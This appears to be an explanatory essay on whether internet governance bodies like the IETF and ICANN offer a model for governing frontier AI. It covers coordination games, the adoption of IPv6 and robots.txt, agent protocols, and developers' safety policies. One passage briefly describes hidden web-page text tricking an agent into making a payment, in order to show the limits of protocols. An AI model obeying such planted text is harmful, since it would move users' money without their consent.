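# Why governing frontier AI differs from coordinating internet protocols

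## What the internet bodies govern and why they are proposed as a model for AI

Internet governance means making and maintaining the shared rules that let tens of thousands of separately owned networks operate as one internet. No single government or company controls it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names and some other identifiers, and five regional registries allocate numeric addresses. The Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations gathering, discusses policy. All of them practise some form of multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers and civil society make rules alongside governments.

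Some engineers and legal scholars propose these bodies, or new ones built like them, as a model for governing artificial intelligence worldwide. Critics say the internet bodies had an unusually easy task and doubt that the same methods would work for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and their development.

### A name, a number and a protocol

Suppose someone types a chatbot's web address into a browser. The address contains a domain name, such as example.com, which is easy to remember but can't be used to route data. The browser needs the matching Internet Protocol (IP) address, a number that identifies a destination on the network. To get it, the browser sends a query to a resolver, a server that often belongs to the user's internet provider. If the resolver has no recent copy of the answer, it queries one of the root servers, which hold the list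 of top-level domains such as .com and .org. The root server directs the resolver to the servers for .com, which direct it to the servers for example.com, and these return the IP address. The browser then opens an encrypted connection to that IP address, and the data crosses several networks on the way.

ICANN coordinates the contents of the root of the domain name system, so that .com leads to the same place from anywhere in the world. A hierarchy of registries allocates IP addresses and ensures that no two holders have the same one. IETF documents specify the formats of the queries, packets and encryption. Browsers work with servers because the programmers of both followed these documents. This ability of separately built systems to work together is called interoperability.

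The bodies behind these contributions differ a good deal in their powers. The IETF, founded in 1986, has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and the groups decide by "rough consensus", without voting. In its own introduction, the IETF says it cannot "control, or even patrol" the internet. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as an agreed description of how to do something, for those who choose to do it. The IETF does not try to mandate or police its use. Networks mostly adopt the standards anyway, because a network that departs from them risks cutting itself off.

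Internet numbers need more administration, because the supply is finite and two holders of the same address would conflict. *The Internet Numbers Registry System* (Housley, Curran and colleagues, 2013) describes how addresses are distributed. ICANN, acting as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, passes blocks of addresses to five regional registries, each covering roughly a continent. These pass smaller blocks to local registries, often internet providers, which serve the final users. The registries try to conserve the supply, hand out addresses in blocks that keep routing manageable, and keep an accurate record of who holds what. They do not decide whether a holder announces its addresses to the rest of the internet. Even this clerical system needs rules about who may run it. The rules of 2001 set criteria for establishing a regional registry, and the *RIR Governance Document Version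 2* (2025), a draft from the registries' joint organisation, the NRO, also covers how to withdraw recognition from one. APNIC's *ASO AC delivers Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document to NRO EC* (2026) reports that the drafters finished a third version in July 2026.

ICANN is the most powerful of the bodies. The US government created it in 1998 to replace an informal system run by researchers, and gave up oversight of it in 2016. ICANN has enforceable contracts with registries, the companies that operate top-level domains, and with registrars, which sell domain names to the public. Governments sit on an advisory committee. As Chatham House explains, the board may reject their advice, though successive changes to the bylaws have strengthened its duty to give reasons.

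### The "IETF for AI"

The most literal version of the analogy came in September 2025 from Mallik Tatipamula, an executive at the equipment maker Ericsson, and Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's core protocols and was then at Google. *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, their post for Communications of the ACM, calls for an "IETF for AI" to write common protocols, above all for communication between AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. It also calls for neutral registries to manage shared resources such as model identifiers and agent IDs. They argue that no company or government owned the internet's protocols, and that neutral management of names and numbers won the trust that made worldwide adoption possible. A handful of large firms control AI today, and Tatipamula and Cerf fear fragmentation and uneven adoption if that continues.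 They also want AI systems to fail more gracefully, but none of their seven lessons addresses the deliberate misuse of powerful models.

Part of this programme is under way. A participant writes in the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) that about 125 people attended a side meeting on agent standards in Montreal in person, and roughly as many attended online. The post gives the example of a chatbot that books a restaurant table through another company's agent, which raises the questions of how the first agent finds the second and how the user limits what either of them learns. Another IETF group is working on a standard way for publishers to state whether AI developers may use their content (Nottingham, 2025). Cerf, who retired from Google in July 2026, now advises a project that would use the domain name system to identify agents (Domain Name Wire, 2026). Rival schemes have already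 appeared, and according to The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*, Cerf expects the one that works best to win, as happened with the internet's own protocols.

The analogy seems sound for helping AI agents from different companies find and recognise one another, which is close to the problem that names, numbers and protocols solved for computers. But while a registry of agents records who is responsible for an agent, it would not establish what the underlying model can do or whether its developer should have released it.

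In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) make a broader case that covers such questions. They propose that private, open bodies write voluntary standards for testing models, disclosing what went into them and reporting flaws. They present this as a second-best solution. Because every real institution falls short of the ideal, they argue, standards should be compared with regulation as governments actually practise it, which they consider slower, less expert and harder to extend across borders. They concede that standards do not bind anyone and that industry may capture the process, but think that good design and government support can contain both problems.

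In the mid-1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers grew tired of the IETF's pace and left to found the World Wide Web Consortium. Mueller and Yoo cite this example and count the freedom to leave as a strength, because it keeps standards bodies responsive. But if a safety rule were expensive to follow, the same freedom would let a developer look for a more lenient body.

### The case against the model

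The critics' argument has four steps:

1. Compliance with internet rules was largely self-enforcing: each network did best to follow them when the others did, without any outside penalty.
2. The bodies that made the rules had a narrow, technical remit.
3. Frontier AI has neither feature, and it carries grave hazards.
4. Rules for frontier AI therefore need enforcement, which means that someone must be able to impose a cost on a developer that breaks them, or block what it does.

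The conclusion depends mainly on the first and third steps. The second step explains that governments could tolerate rule-making by engineers and a private corporation because the subject looked too small to fight over. If the internet bodies in fact settled large political questions, they are a better precedent for AI than the critics allow.

Charles Mok, a Stanford research scholar and long-time participant in ICANN, explains what made ICANN's remit special in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (March 2026). He was answering a list of questions by Chris McElroy, who had observed in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* that ICANN manages a root that must be unique, while AI has no root. Mok starts from the same fact. A domain name must lead to only one place, so somebody has to keep a single authoritative list. That technical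 need matched a political wish of the time for "one world, one Internet", and the US government was willing to give up control of the list. Uniqueness also provided funding, since companies can charge for unique names and part of the money reaches ICANN. Mok observes that hardly anyone wants one world with one AI. Users want a choice of products, and most governments regard "AI sovereignty" as a way to protect their autonomy, languages and cultures, whereas "internet sovereignty" suggests shutdowns and fragmentation.

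This is a strong argument against copying ICANN, but a weaker one against common rules. Aircraft have international safety standards even though many companies build them and nobody wants a single model of airliner. Mok's point does show that AI developers have no technical reason to gather around one institution. The practical consequence, according to Mark Datysgeld's comment on McElroy's article, is that people can get around policies they dislike. Whoever held the root held something everyone needed, but anyone can copy and retrain a model whose weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) are public. He suggests looking for AI's chokepoints elsewhere, perhaps in the supply of computing power, though he doubts that any will prove binding.

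Mok thinks AI governance has something to learn from the internet bodies. He sees the multistakeholder model as essentially a way to share power and make decisions from below, and he thinks AI governance does neither, with large companies and governments dominating it. Sophia Bekele, who founded the company DotConnectAfrica, took Mok to be offering ICANN as a template and replied in *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that ICANN's own record shows capture and exclusion. Mok answered that he had meant the opposite and that ICANN cannot be a model for AI, although it included civil society from the beginning. Bekele then quoted a 2024 post in which he called ICANN a "potential model". The two now agree that ICANN cannot be a model for AI, but they still differ on whether the internet bodies shared power in practice. Her evidence also bears directly on how technical those bodies' work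 was.

### How narrow was the remit?

On paper, ICANN's mandate is very narrow. The *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) limit it to the stable and secure operation of the internet's unique identifiers. It may not regulate the services that use those identifiers or the content those services carry, and no government has given it regulatory authority. Sabbah and Uziel (2026), in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, place ICANN and the IETF in the internet's "logical" layer, above the cables and below human activity. They note that in AI, the proprietary models of a few firms dominate the logical layer, and the largest companies operate in all three layers.

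Trademark disputes tested the boundary early. A domain name is a database entry but also a word, and people registered other people's brands. Since 1999 ICANN's dispute policy has let a trademark owner take a name away from its holder. The owner must show that the name is confusingly similar to the mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. Deciding whether someone acted in bad faith means judging their conduct. The bylaws put disputes over the registration of names within ICANN's mission and disputes over their use outside it, but they allow for such judgements by letting registration policies take use into account.

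Abuse of domain names has put further pressure on ICANN to widen its remit. Since 2024 its contracts have obliged registries and registrars to act against names that serve phishing, malware and similar attacks, which can still be seen as protecting the naming system. That is harder to say of the terms ICANN added to contracts for new top-level domains at governments' request, outside its normal consensus process. *Regulating Online Content through the Internet Architecture* warns that if ICANN enforced these terms, private companies could end up policing content without safeguards for free expression. Under a later plan, ICANN would have enforced registries' own commitments, possibly including commitments about content, once an outside monitor found a breach. Domain Incite's *ICANN content policing power grab may be dead* reported resistance within ICANN from registries and registrars, who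 objected that content had no place in the contracts.

The dispute over .africa was about who may speak for a continent and had almost no technical content. Bekele's company, DotConnectAfrica, applied to run the domain, and the African Union, which supported a rival, opposed it through ICANN's governmental committee. The company took the matter to ICANN's independent review process and, as Bekele recounts, won a finding that the board had violated its own bylaws. The domain still went to the rival. A lawsuit then failed on procedural grounds because the company had earlier argued that the review was its only forum. This is the losing side's account, and its further charges of misconduct by ICANN staff never came to trial. ICANN had to choose between the applicants because only one .africa can exist. Mok credits this uniqueness with holding the system together, but it also gives people a reason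 to fight over the system's decisions.

Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* quotes Milton Mueller, a historian of ICANN, as saying, "What seemed small and technical turned out to be very big and political." He is encouraged that ICANN survived the politics and refused to remove Russian domain names after the invasion of Ukraine. He would explore multistakeholder and industry-led arrangements for AI before relying on national controls alone, because states tend to turn technologies into weapons or tools of surveillance.

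The second premise therefore needs rewording. The remit covered only registry entries and the terms for holding them, but its effects were often political. With that change, the premise still distinguishes the internet from frontier AI, where the rules would concern what companies may build and release. The hard cases also give Milton Mueller's optimism less support than he suggests. ICANN settled conflicts over trademarks and abuse through binding contracts and adjudication, with little reliance on voluntary adoption. In the Russian case, it proved its independence by declining to act, but an overseer of dangerous models would sometimes have to intervene to prove the same thing.

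### A broad remit without power

The Internet Governance Forum has the opposite design. Governments at a UN summit in Tunis asked for it in the WSIS's *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), and gave it a mandate broad enough for almost any question about the internet, including misuse and issues that no existing body covers. They also specified that it would have no oversight function, follow a non-binding process, and stay out of technical operations. It may make recommendations "where appropriate". Governments probably accepted this breadth because the Forum's conclusions could not bind anyone.

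Twenty years later, the UN General Assembly made the Forum permanent in its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) and praised the more than 170 national, regional and youth forums that have formed around it. The Forum remains a platform for discussion. The same resolution refers to two separate efforts on AI, a scientific panel to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance among governments and other stakeholders. The resolution gives neither the power to make binding rules.

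## When following an internet standard is in each network's own interest

The critics' first premise is that internet rules were largely self-enforcing, meaning that once everyone complies, nobody gains by being the only one to stop. This doesn't guarantee that anyone will start following a rule, or that the rule is a good one. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan contrast this kind of compliance with coercion by third parties. They cite some evidence from private contracts that penalties can crowd out cooperation the parties would have continued without them, so adding an enforcer to a rule that already enforces itself may do harm.

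Following an internet standard can be in each network's own interest because of network effects: a standard becomes more valuable to each user as more others use it. In an invented example, ten networks are deciding whether to adopt a shared protocol. Each adopter gains 1 for every other network on the protocol, because the two can exchange traffic, and loses 4 from running it. A network that stays off gets 0. If *k* others have adopted, adopting yields *k* − 4, so a network gains 5 by joining nine others but loses 1 by joining three.

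Two outcomes are stable. If all ten networks have adopted, one that leaves drops from 5 to 0, so nobody leaves. If none has adopted, the first to do so would lose 4 and have no one to talk to, so nobody starts. The tipping point is four other adopters, since a network does better to stay out below that number and to join above it. This is a coordination game, in which each party wants to do what the others do. It explains why compliance with an established standard can last for decades without enforcement, and why a new standard can fail to catch on even if everyone would be better off with it.

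Outside help can get a standard past the tipping point. Suppose a sponsor pays the costs of five of the ten networks. A sixth then gains 1 by joining, because five others already use the protocol. A seventh gains 2, and soon all ten use it. The sponsor can then stop paying, since each network gets 5 without the subsidy.

The US government did something like this with TCP/IP, the internet's core protocols. According to the book chapter *Internet Governance*, the National Science Foundation chose TCP/IP for its own network in 1985, and the military paid for gateways that linked other kinds of network to the internet. TCP/IP had competitors at the time, including one that the telephone companies backed. The chapter treats standard-setting as a classic coordination problem, but notes that companies and countries can manipulate standards for advantage. Even when they all want a single standard,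 they may fight over whose to use.

Komaitis (2026), in *Internet Protocols, Power and the Rebirth of the Border*, goes further and argues that early internet governance as a whole depended on American dominance, which other countries tolerated because the US government rarely used it. That seems a fair description of US oversight of the domain name system's root, but it explains less about protocols. In the example, the sponsor's money matters for reaching the stable outcome but hardly at all for staying there. Once TCP/IP had become the standard, a network that dropped it would have lost its connections regardless of what the US government wanted.

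### Standards that connect and standards that restrain

Following a standard is not always in each party's own interest. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) distinguishes standards by the problem they address. Some address network effects, where the parties face a coordination game. Others address traditional externalities such as pollution, where one party's actions harm others. These parties face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating.

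They also distinguish externalities caused by physical things and technology from those caused by government policymaking. If two countries require incompatible tests for the same medical device, for instance, the problem comes from their rules rather than the device. They argue that each of the four resulting combinations typically leads to a different mix of private and public governance, at a national, regional or global level depending on how far the problem reaches.

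Suppose instead that the ten networks are deciding whether to block harmful traffic sent by their own customers. Blocking lowers a network's own payoff by 4 and raises the payoff of each of the other nine by 1. The table compares one network's payoffs in the two situations.

| Other networks that comply | Adopt the shared protocol | Stay off it | Block harmful traffic | Let it through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
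| 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

If all ten networks comply, each gets 5 in either situation. A network that leaves the shared protocol loses its connections and falls to 0. But a network that stops blocking rises to 9, because the other nine still protect it. Whatever the others do, a network gets 4 more by letting the traffic through than by blocking it. So all ten let it through and get 0, although each would prefer that everyone block it.

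The same standards body can produce both kinds of rule, in the same format and by the same rough consensus. Whether a network will follow a rule depends on what it loses by not following it.

### The slow spread of IPv6

IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, tests the coordination half of this account. The older version, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, which is too few for the devices now online. The IETF published the first complete specification of IPv6 in 1998, and the central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011. But *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of people reaching Google over IPv6 did not pass half until 28 March 2026, when it reached 50.10%. The figure was 73% in France and 10% in Spain. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower worldwide figure of 42%, mainly because APNIC weights each country by its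 estimated number of internet users.

On 1 January 1983, the operators of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, shut down every machine and restarted it on a new protocol, TCP/IP. Huston (2026), in *IPv6*, contrasts that "flag day" with the present, when no one can order every network to switch. A device that has only IPv6 also can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv4, so a network that adopts IPv6 has to keep running IPv4 until nearly everyone else has moved.

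In the example, not adopting was no longer worth 0, because a network without IPv6 could already reach all nine of the others over IPv4. Each new adopter therefore added almost nothing to what that network could reach, while adopting IPv6 still cost 4.

APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) describes why networks were slow to adopt IPv6. It was no faster or more secure than IPv4, and its main benefit was protection against a future shortage of addresses. Application developers had no reason to support it before operating systems did, operating system developers had none before internet providers did, and providers had none before there were applications to use it. A provider short of IPv4 addresses could instead install network address translation, which lets many devices share one address, without waiting for anyone else. By late 2024 some 20 billion devices were using about 3 billion IPv4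 addresses. The price of an address was steady at around $30 to $40, which suggests that the shortage was no longer pressing. If IPv6 adoption continues along its linear trend since 2020, it will reach 100% in late 2045.

Networks adopted IPv6 faster where their own costs changed. The shift to 4G let mobile operators run both IPv4 and IPv6 at no extra cost, and new entrants such as Reliance Jio in India found it cheaper to build mainly on IPv6. Policy may have helped too. Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6* credits Brazil's progress, measured in October 2026, to two decades of coordinated investment, policy and training. Large intermediaries also matter a great deal. More than half of the website hosts in one set of measurements offer IPv6, but CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* points out that this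 depends heavily on big hosting and cloud companies. When one of these companies enables IPv6, thousands of its customers may get it without having to choose it.

APNIC does not see the long wait for IPv6 as a failure, since established providers had paid for IPv4 equipment and sensibly kept using it. That seems right, but it also shows the difficulty of relying on each network's own interest. Networks followed standards because they needed to connect, and while IPv4 met that need, a shared shortage of addresses and the IETF's backing for IPv6 moved them only slowly.

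### Rules a network can break and stay connected

Every packet of data carries its sender's address, which an attacker can forge. In a DNS amplification attack, the attacker sends small queries to domain name servers with the victim's address as the sender, and the servers send their much larger answers to the victim. The network that hosts the attacker's machine could prevent this by dropping outgoing packets whose source addresses do not belong to it, and the IETF has recommended such filtering since 2000. But the operator pays to set up and maintain the filters, which mostly protect people on other networks, and its own packets arrive just as reliably without them.

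The right-hand side of the table shows this case, but its numbers are exaggerated, because many operators do filter, out of professional habit or concern for their reputation. A poor incentive more often produces patchy compliance than none. For this kind of attack, patchy compliance still leaves the attacker many places to start from. Cloudflare (2026) reports that DNS amplification rose by 215% in the third quarter of 2026 as attackers abandoned a similar technique. Because attackers were switching methods, the increase doesn't measure how many networks filter, but it does show that attackers can still find networks that let forged packets out.

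Robots.txt raises the same issue on the web. It is a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, should not visit. Web developers began using it as an informal convention in 1994, and the IETF made it a standard in 2022 but added no technical means of enforcing it. A crawler has to follow HTTP, the web's basic protocol, to get any pages, but it can ignore robots.txt and still receive every page it requests unless the owner blocks it by other means.

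Search engines had their own reasons to comply. They sent visitors to the sites they crawled and wanted to stay welcome there. A company that collects text to train an AI model may need each page only once and may send few visitors back, so it may have less reason to comply. At an Internet Governance Forum workshop in June 2025, however, a World Wide Web Consortium staff member argued that AI companies depend on the web and would hurt themselves if they impoverished it until nothing was left to collect (Digital Watch, *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, 2025).

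That is true of the companies taken together, but a single company keeps the whole benefit of the pages it takes while all of them share the damage, so the argument has the same problem as filtering. A publisher can block the crawlers it manages to identify, or go to court, but both are enforcement. The IETF's planned signals for whether AI developers may use a publisher's content will face the same limit. An agreed way to write "do not train on this" removes the excuse of not having understood, and may help a publisher who sues, but it does not give a crawler's operator a reason to obey.

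### Protocols for AI agents

AI has connecting standards too, and they have spread quickly. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to give AI applications a common way to use outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. Its competitors OpenAI and Google had announced support by April 2025. Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) that month with more than 50 partner companies. A2A lets agents built by different companies pass tasks to one another. In June 2025, Google handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

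Network effects explain much of this speed. Linking 10 AI applications to 100 tools could take as many as 1,000 connectors without a common protocol, but takes only 110 adapters with one, because each application and each tool needs just one. MCP becomes more useful to application developers as more tools support it, and to tool developers as more applications do. It also avoided the problem that held back IPv6, because no earlier protocol already connected everyone and developers could add MCP without giving anything up.

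Vint Cerf welcomed both protocols at the 2025 workshop. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he compared a chain of agents to the parlour game in which a whispered message gets garbled as it passes from player to player, and he hoped that well-defined exchanges would prevent this. He also suggested that the protocols could help with liability by clarifying which agent was responsible for which outcome. But he did not expect them to make risky applications safe. For uses such as medical diagnosis, he said, any regulation should focus on the risk to users, and providers should have to show that they had taken widely agreed steps to reduce it.

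It makes sense to keep these tasks apart, because a message format defines only what a valid request looks like. Suppose an agent asks a bank's payment tool to transfer $500, with the account, amount and recipient in the right fields, and the tool makes the payment. The request would look the same if hidden text on a web page had tricked the agent into sending it. Designers can add useful safeguards such as proof of identity, spending limits and a log of who did what, but these, like a registry of agents, don't determine what the underlying model can do.

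The word "interoperability" can obscure this difference. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a technical sense, for systems that connect, and in a regulatory sense, for rules that overlap and fit together across countries. Companies that sell abroad have some reason to want matching rules, which make trade cheaper, but they would get that benefit whether the rules were lax or strict.

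Some evidence on the adoption of AI standards fits this pattern, though not quite for the expected reason. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on regulating AI through private regulators, cites a study by von Ingersleben-Seip which found that technical standards for AI had been successfully adopted but ethical ones had not. The study attributes this partly to large differences in values between countries and partly to ethical standards being public goods, whose benefits also reach those who contribute nothing. *Both eyes open* accepts only the first explanation, because the data show countries wanting different standards rather than leaving the effort to others. If so, part of the problem lies outside the prisoner's dilemma, and penalties would do little about that part because there is no agreed rule to enforce.

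Two other speakers at the workshop doubted that AI companies and governments had enough reason to agree on rules. William Drake, a longtime scholar of internet governance, recalled that telephone networks had to interconnect and radio users had to avoid interfering with one another, so governments had a strong incentive to agree, however much they fought over the details. He found it unclear which parts of AI require coordination in the same way. Alejandro Pisanty, a former member of ICANN's board, asked why OpenAI, Google or Meta would agree to limit themselves. By his account, the domain name companies negotiated because they feared strong competition rules from the US government. If he is right, even ICANN owed part of its success to the threat of regulation.

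Parties with many users can change what others must do to reach them. For years, many senders of bulk email neglected the standards for proving that a message really came from the address it gave. In February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo began to require such proof from bulk senders. Large AI platforms could similarly refuse to connect with agents whose developers had not passed a safety test. But someone would have to choose the test and shut out those who failed it, which is enforcement with disconnection as the penalty. It would also work only on developers who need the connection, and a company can train a frontier model and sell access to it without meeting any other developer's safety standard.

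## Why competition between AI developers weakens voluntary safety rules

A network that abandons the internet's core protocols can no longer communicate with the rest of the internet, but a developer that skips a costly safety test on a frontier model can still serve its customers as before. Customers can rarely tell from the model's answers whether anyone ran the test. If the test takes two months, skipping it may also let the developer release its model two months earlier and win customers from a slower rival.

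Suppose two developers must each choose between testing a new model fully and rushing it out. If both test, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one rushes, it captures most of the market and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both rush, neither gets ahead and each gets 1. Whatever its rival does, a developer gets 1 more by rushing than by testing, so both rush, although both would prefer that both test. This is a prisoner's dilemma, whereas networks choosing a protocol were in a coordination game.

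A public promise to test doesn't change these payoffs, but a penalty does. Suppose a regulator catches a developer that rushes with probability *p* and fines it *F*. Testing becomes the better choice once the expected fine, *pF*, exceeds the 1 extra that a developer earns by rushing. If the regulator catches half of the developers that rush, *F* must exceed 2. If it catches one in ten, *F* must exceed 10, which is two and a half times the most a developer can earn in the game. If rushing earned 3 extra instead of 1, both fines would have to triple.

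### When rushing endangers the rusher too

The main objection to this picture is that it leaves out the danger the tests are meant to detect. Suppose that if either or both developers rush, there is a chance *q* of a disaster that lowers each developer's payoff by 10. A developer that rushes alone then has an expected payoff of 4 − 10*q*, compared with 3 for testing, so rushing alone is worse than testing once *q* exceeds 0.1. But if the other developer is already rushing, the chance of disaster is *q* either way, and rushing still yields 1 more than testing. The table gives one developer's expected payoffs.

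| This developer | The other developer | No risk of disaster | 20% risk if anyone rushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | 3 | 3 |
| Rushes | Tests | 4 | 2 |
| Tests | Rushes | 0 | −2 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 1 | −1 |

In the right-hand column, "both test" and "both rush" are both stable. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. With a 20% risk, a developer does better by testing if it thinks the chance that the other will test is above one half. In general, that chance must exceed 0.1/*q*, so the more dangerous rushing is, the less confident a developer needs to be that the other will test.

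Trust is harder with more rivals. If a developer has four rivals and any one of them can create the danger by rushing, it has to be confident that all four will test. Suppose it gives each of them an independent 80% chance of testing. The chance that all four test is only 41%, so with the same payoffs the developer does better to rush, even though it thinks each rival will probably test.

On this reading, trust and verification may matter more than punishment, because a developer that could see its rivals testing would have no reason to rush. A large enough fine would also work, but mainly by getting every developer to test, after which it would rarely be needed.

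Nobody knows *q*, so which game the developers are in depends partly on their estimates of it. A developer that puts *q* at 0.05 will believe it is still in a prisoner's dilemma. The loss of 10 from a disaster also includes only the developer's own losses. If everyone else would lose 1,000, a 5% risk means an expected loss of 50 for the public, and both developers would still rush. So even if fear of disaster restrains developers, it may leave the public with far more risk than it would accept.

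Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how developers, cloud providers and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Preparing for accidents is a slightly different problem from skipped tests. Free-riding partly explains the neglect of joint preparation, as in a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone benefits from preparation but the cost falls on whoever slows down or pays for spare capacity.

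Mengesha also cites experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players had to contribute enough together to avert a climate catastrophe. When players were unsure what the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Mengesha attributes this to lower expectations of what others would do, which looks more like a failed assurance game. An experimental game differs greatly from a commercial race, but the finding is a warning for AI, where developers disagree about how much capability is dangerous.

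Mengesha proposes a public registry in which each organisation files "if-then" plans, stating what would trigger a response and what it would then do. The registry would mostly address uncertainty. Mengesha thinks transparency could substantially improve coordination without legal commitments, but grants that dealing with free-riding would ideally require institutions that can verify commitments and enforce reciprocity.

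### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

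Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore recommends safeguards for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

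In an appendix, Anthropic explains how its competitors' behaviour will affect its own. The main commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make an equally strong argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

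Anthropic promises to match careful competitors, as a player in an assurance game would. The promise has the same weakness as the example with four rivals, because a single competitor with poor or unknown safeguards releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the revision as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change from inside the company, says that making such specific commitments was a mistake. The episode is good evidence that a unilateral promise is hard to keep when developers are racing each other. But Anthropic says it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it pauses and reckless rivals overtake it. It gave up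 the promise because it expected that keeping it would eventually put the company at a disadvantage.

OpenAI kept a firmer rule but included an exception. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. However, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

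Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. Its conditions restrict when OpenAI can copy the least careful rival, and a public announcement would at least warn everyone else. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. The clause may not last, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

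Developers sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training while the company strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI has since sought to involve other developers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff in September about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards.

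OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed one version of the idea. Each developer would adopt "common limits" on its models and promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures over time, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's in return. Under the assurance reading, this is the right kind of exchange, because each company can now see some of the other's progress.

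Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within a limit on pretraining loss and still make its model much more capable. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* also casts doubt on whether all the frontier developers will easily agree on a method. OpenAI itself does not seem to expect trust to be enough. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by developers together with government measures that "shift incentives" and make monitoring easier.

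### Private standards and the threat behind them

Standards bodies could still write the rules if something else gave developers a reason to follow them. Before the present race began, Peter Cihon of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute examined this possibility in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019). He was hopeful about international standards, which had spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries and led companies to bear significant costs for the environment's sake. But he concluded that market forces would not spread standards for fundamental research, or for other practices far removed from a sale. Customers who can ask for a certificate with a finished product are not there when a laboratory decides how carefully to run an experiment.

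Cihon looked to treaties, national mandates and government purchasing to fill this gap. He also thought standards could build trust, because a laboratory that credibly commits to one gives its competitors partial information about its practices. In 2019 the leading laboratories that shared his concerns were absent from the standards bodies. Several now belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that identifies safe practices, but commercial pressure to move fast has also grown.

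Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo, who defend private standards as a second-best solution, concede that some standards, such as those against algorithmic bias, impose costs without an immediate benefit. They think companies may adopt these anyway, because governments might impose stricter rules if private ones look inadequate. A study of corporate environmentalism by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett supports the idea that the threat of regulation changes companies' behaviour. Mueller and Yoo advise governments to keep that threat credible by watching the industry and periodically reviewing whether to intervene.

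They also doubt that competition between standards bodies would become a race to the bottom. If the companies left a demanding body for a lenient one, academics and civil society groups could stay behind and write a stricter standard. Companies that followed the weaker standard would then risk a public backlash, and perhaps the regulation they had hoped to escape.

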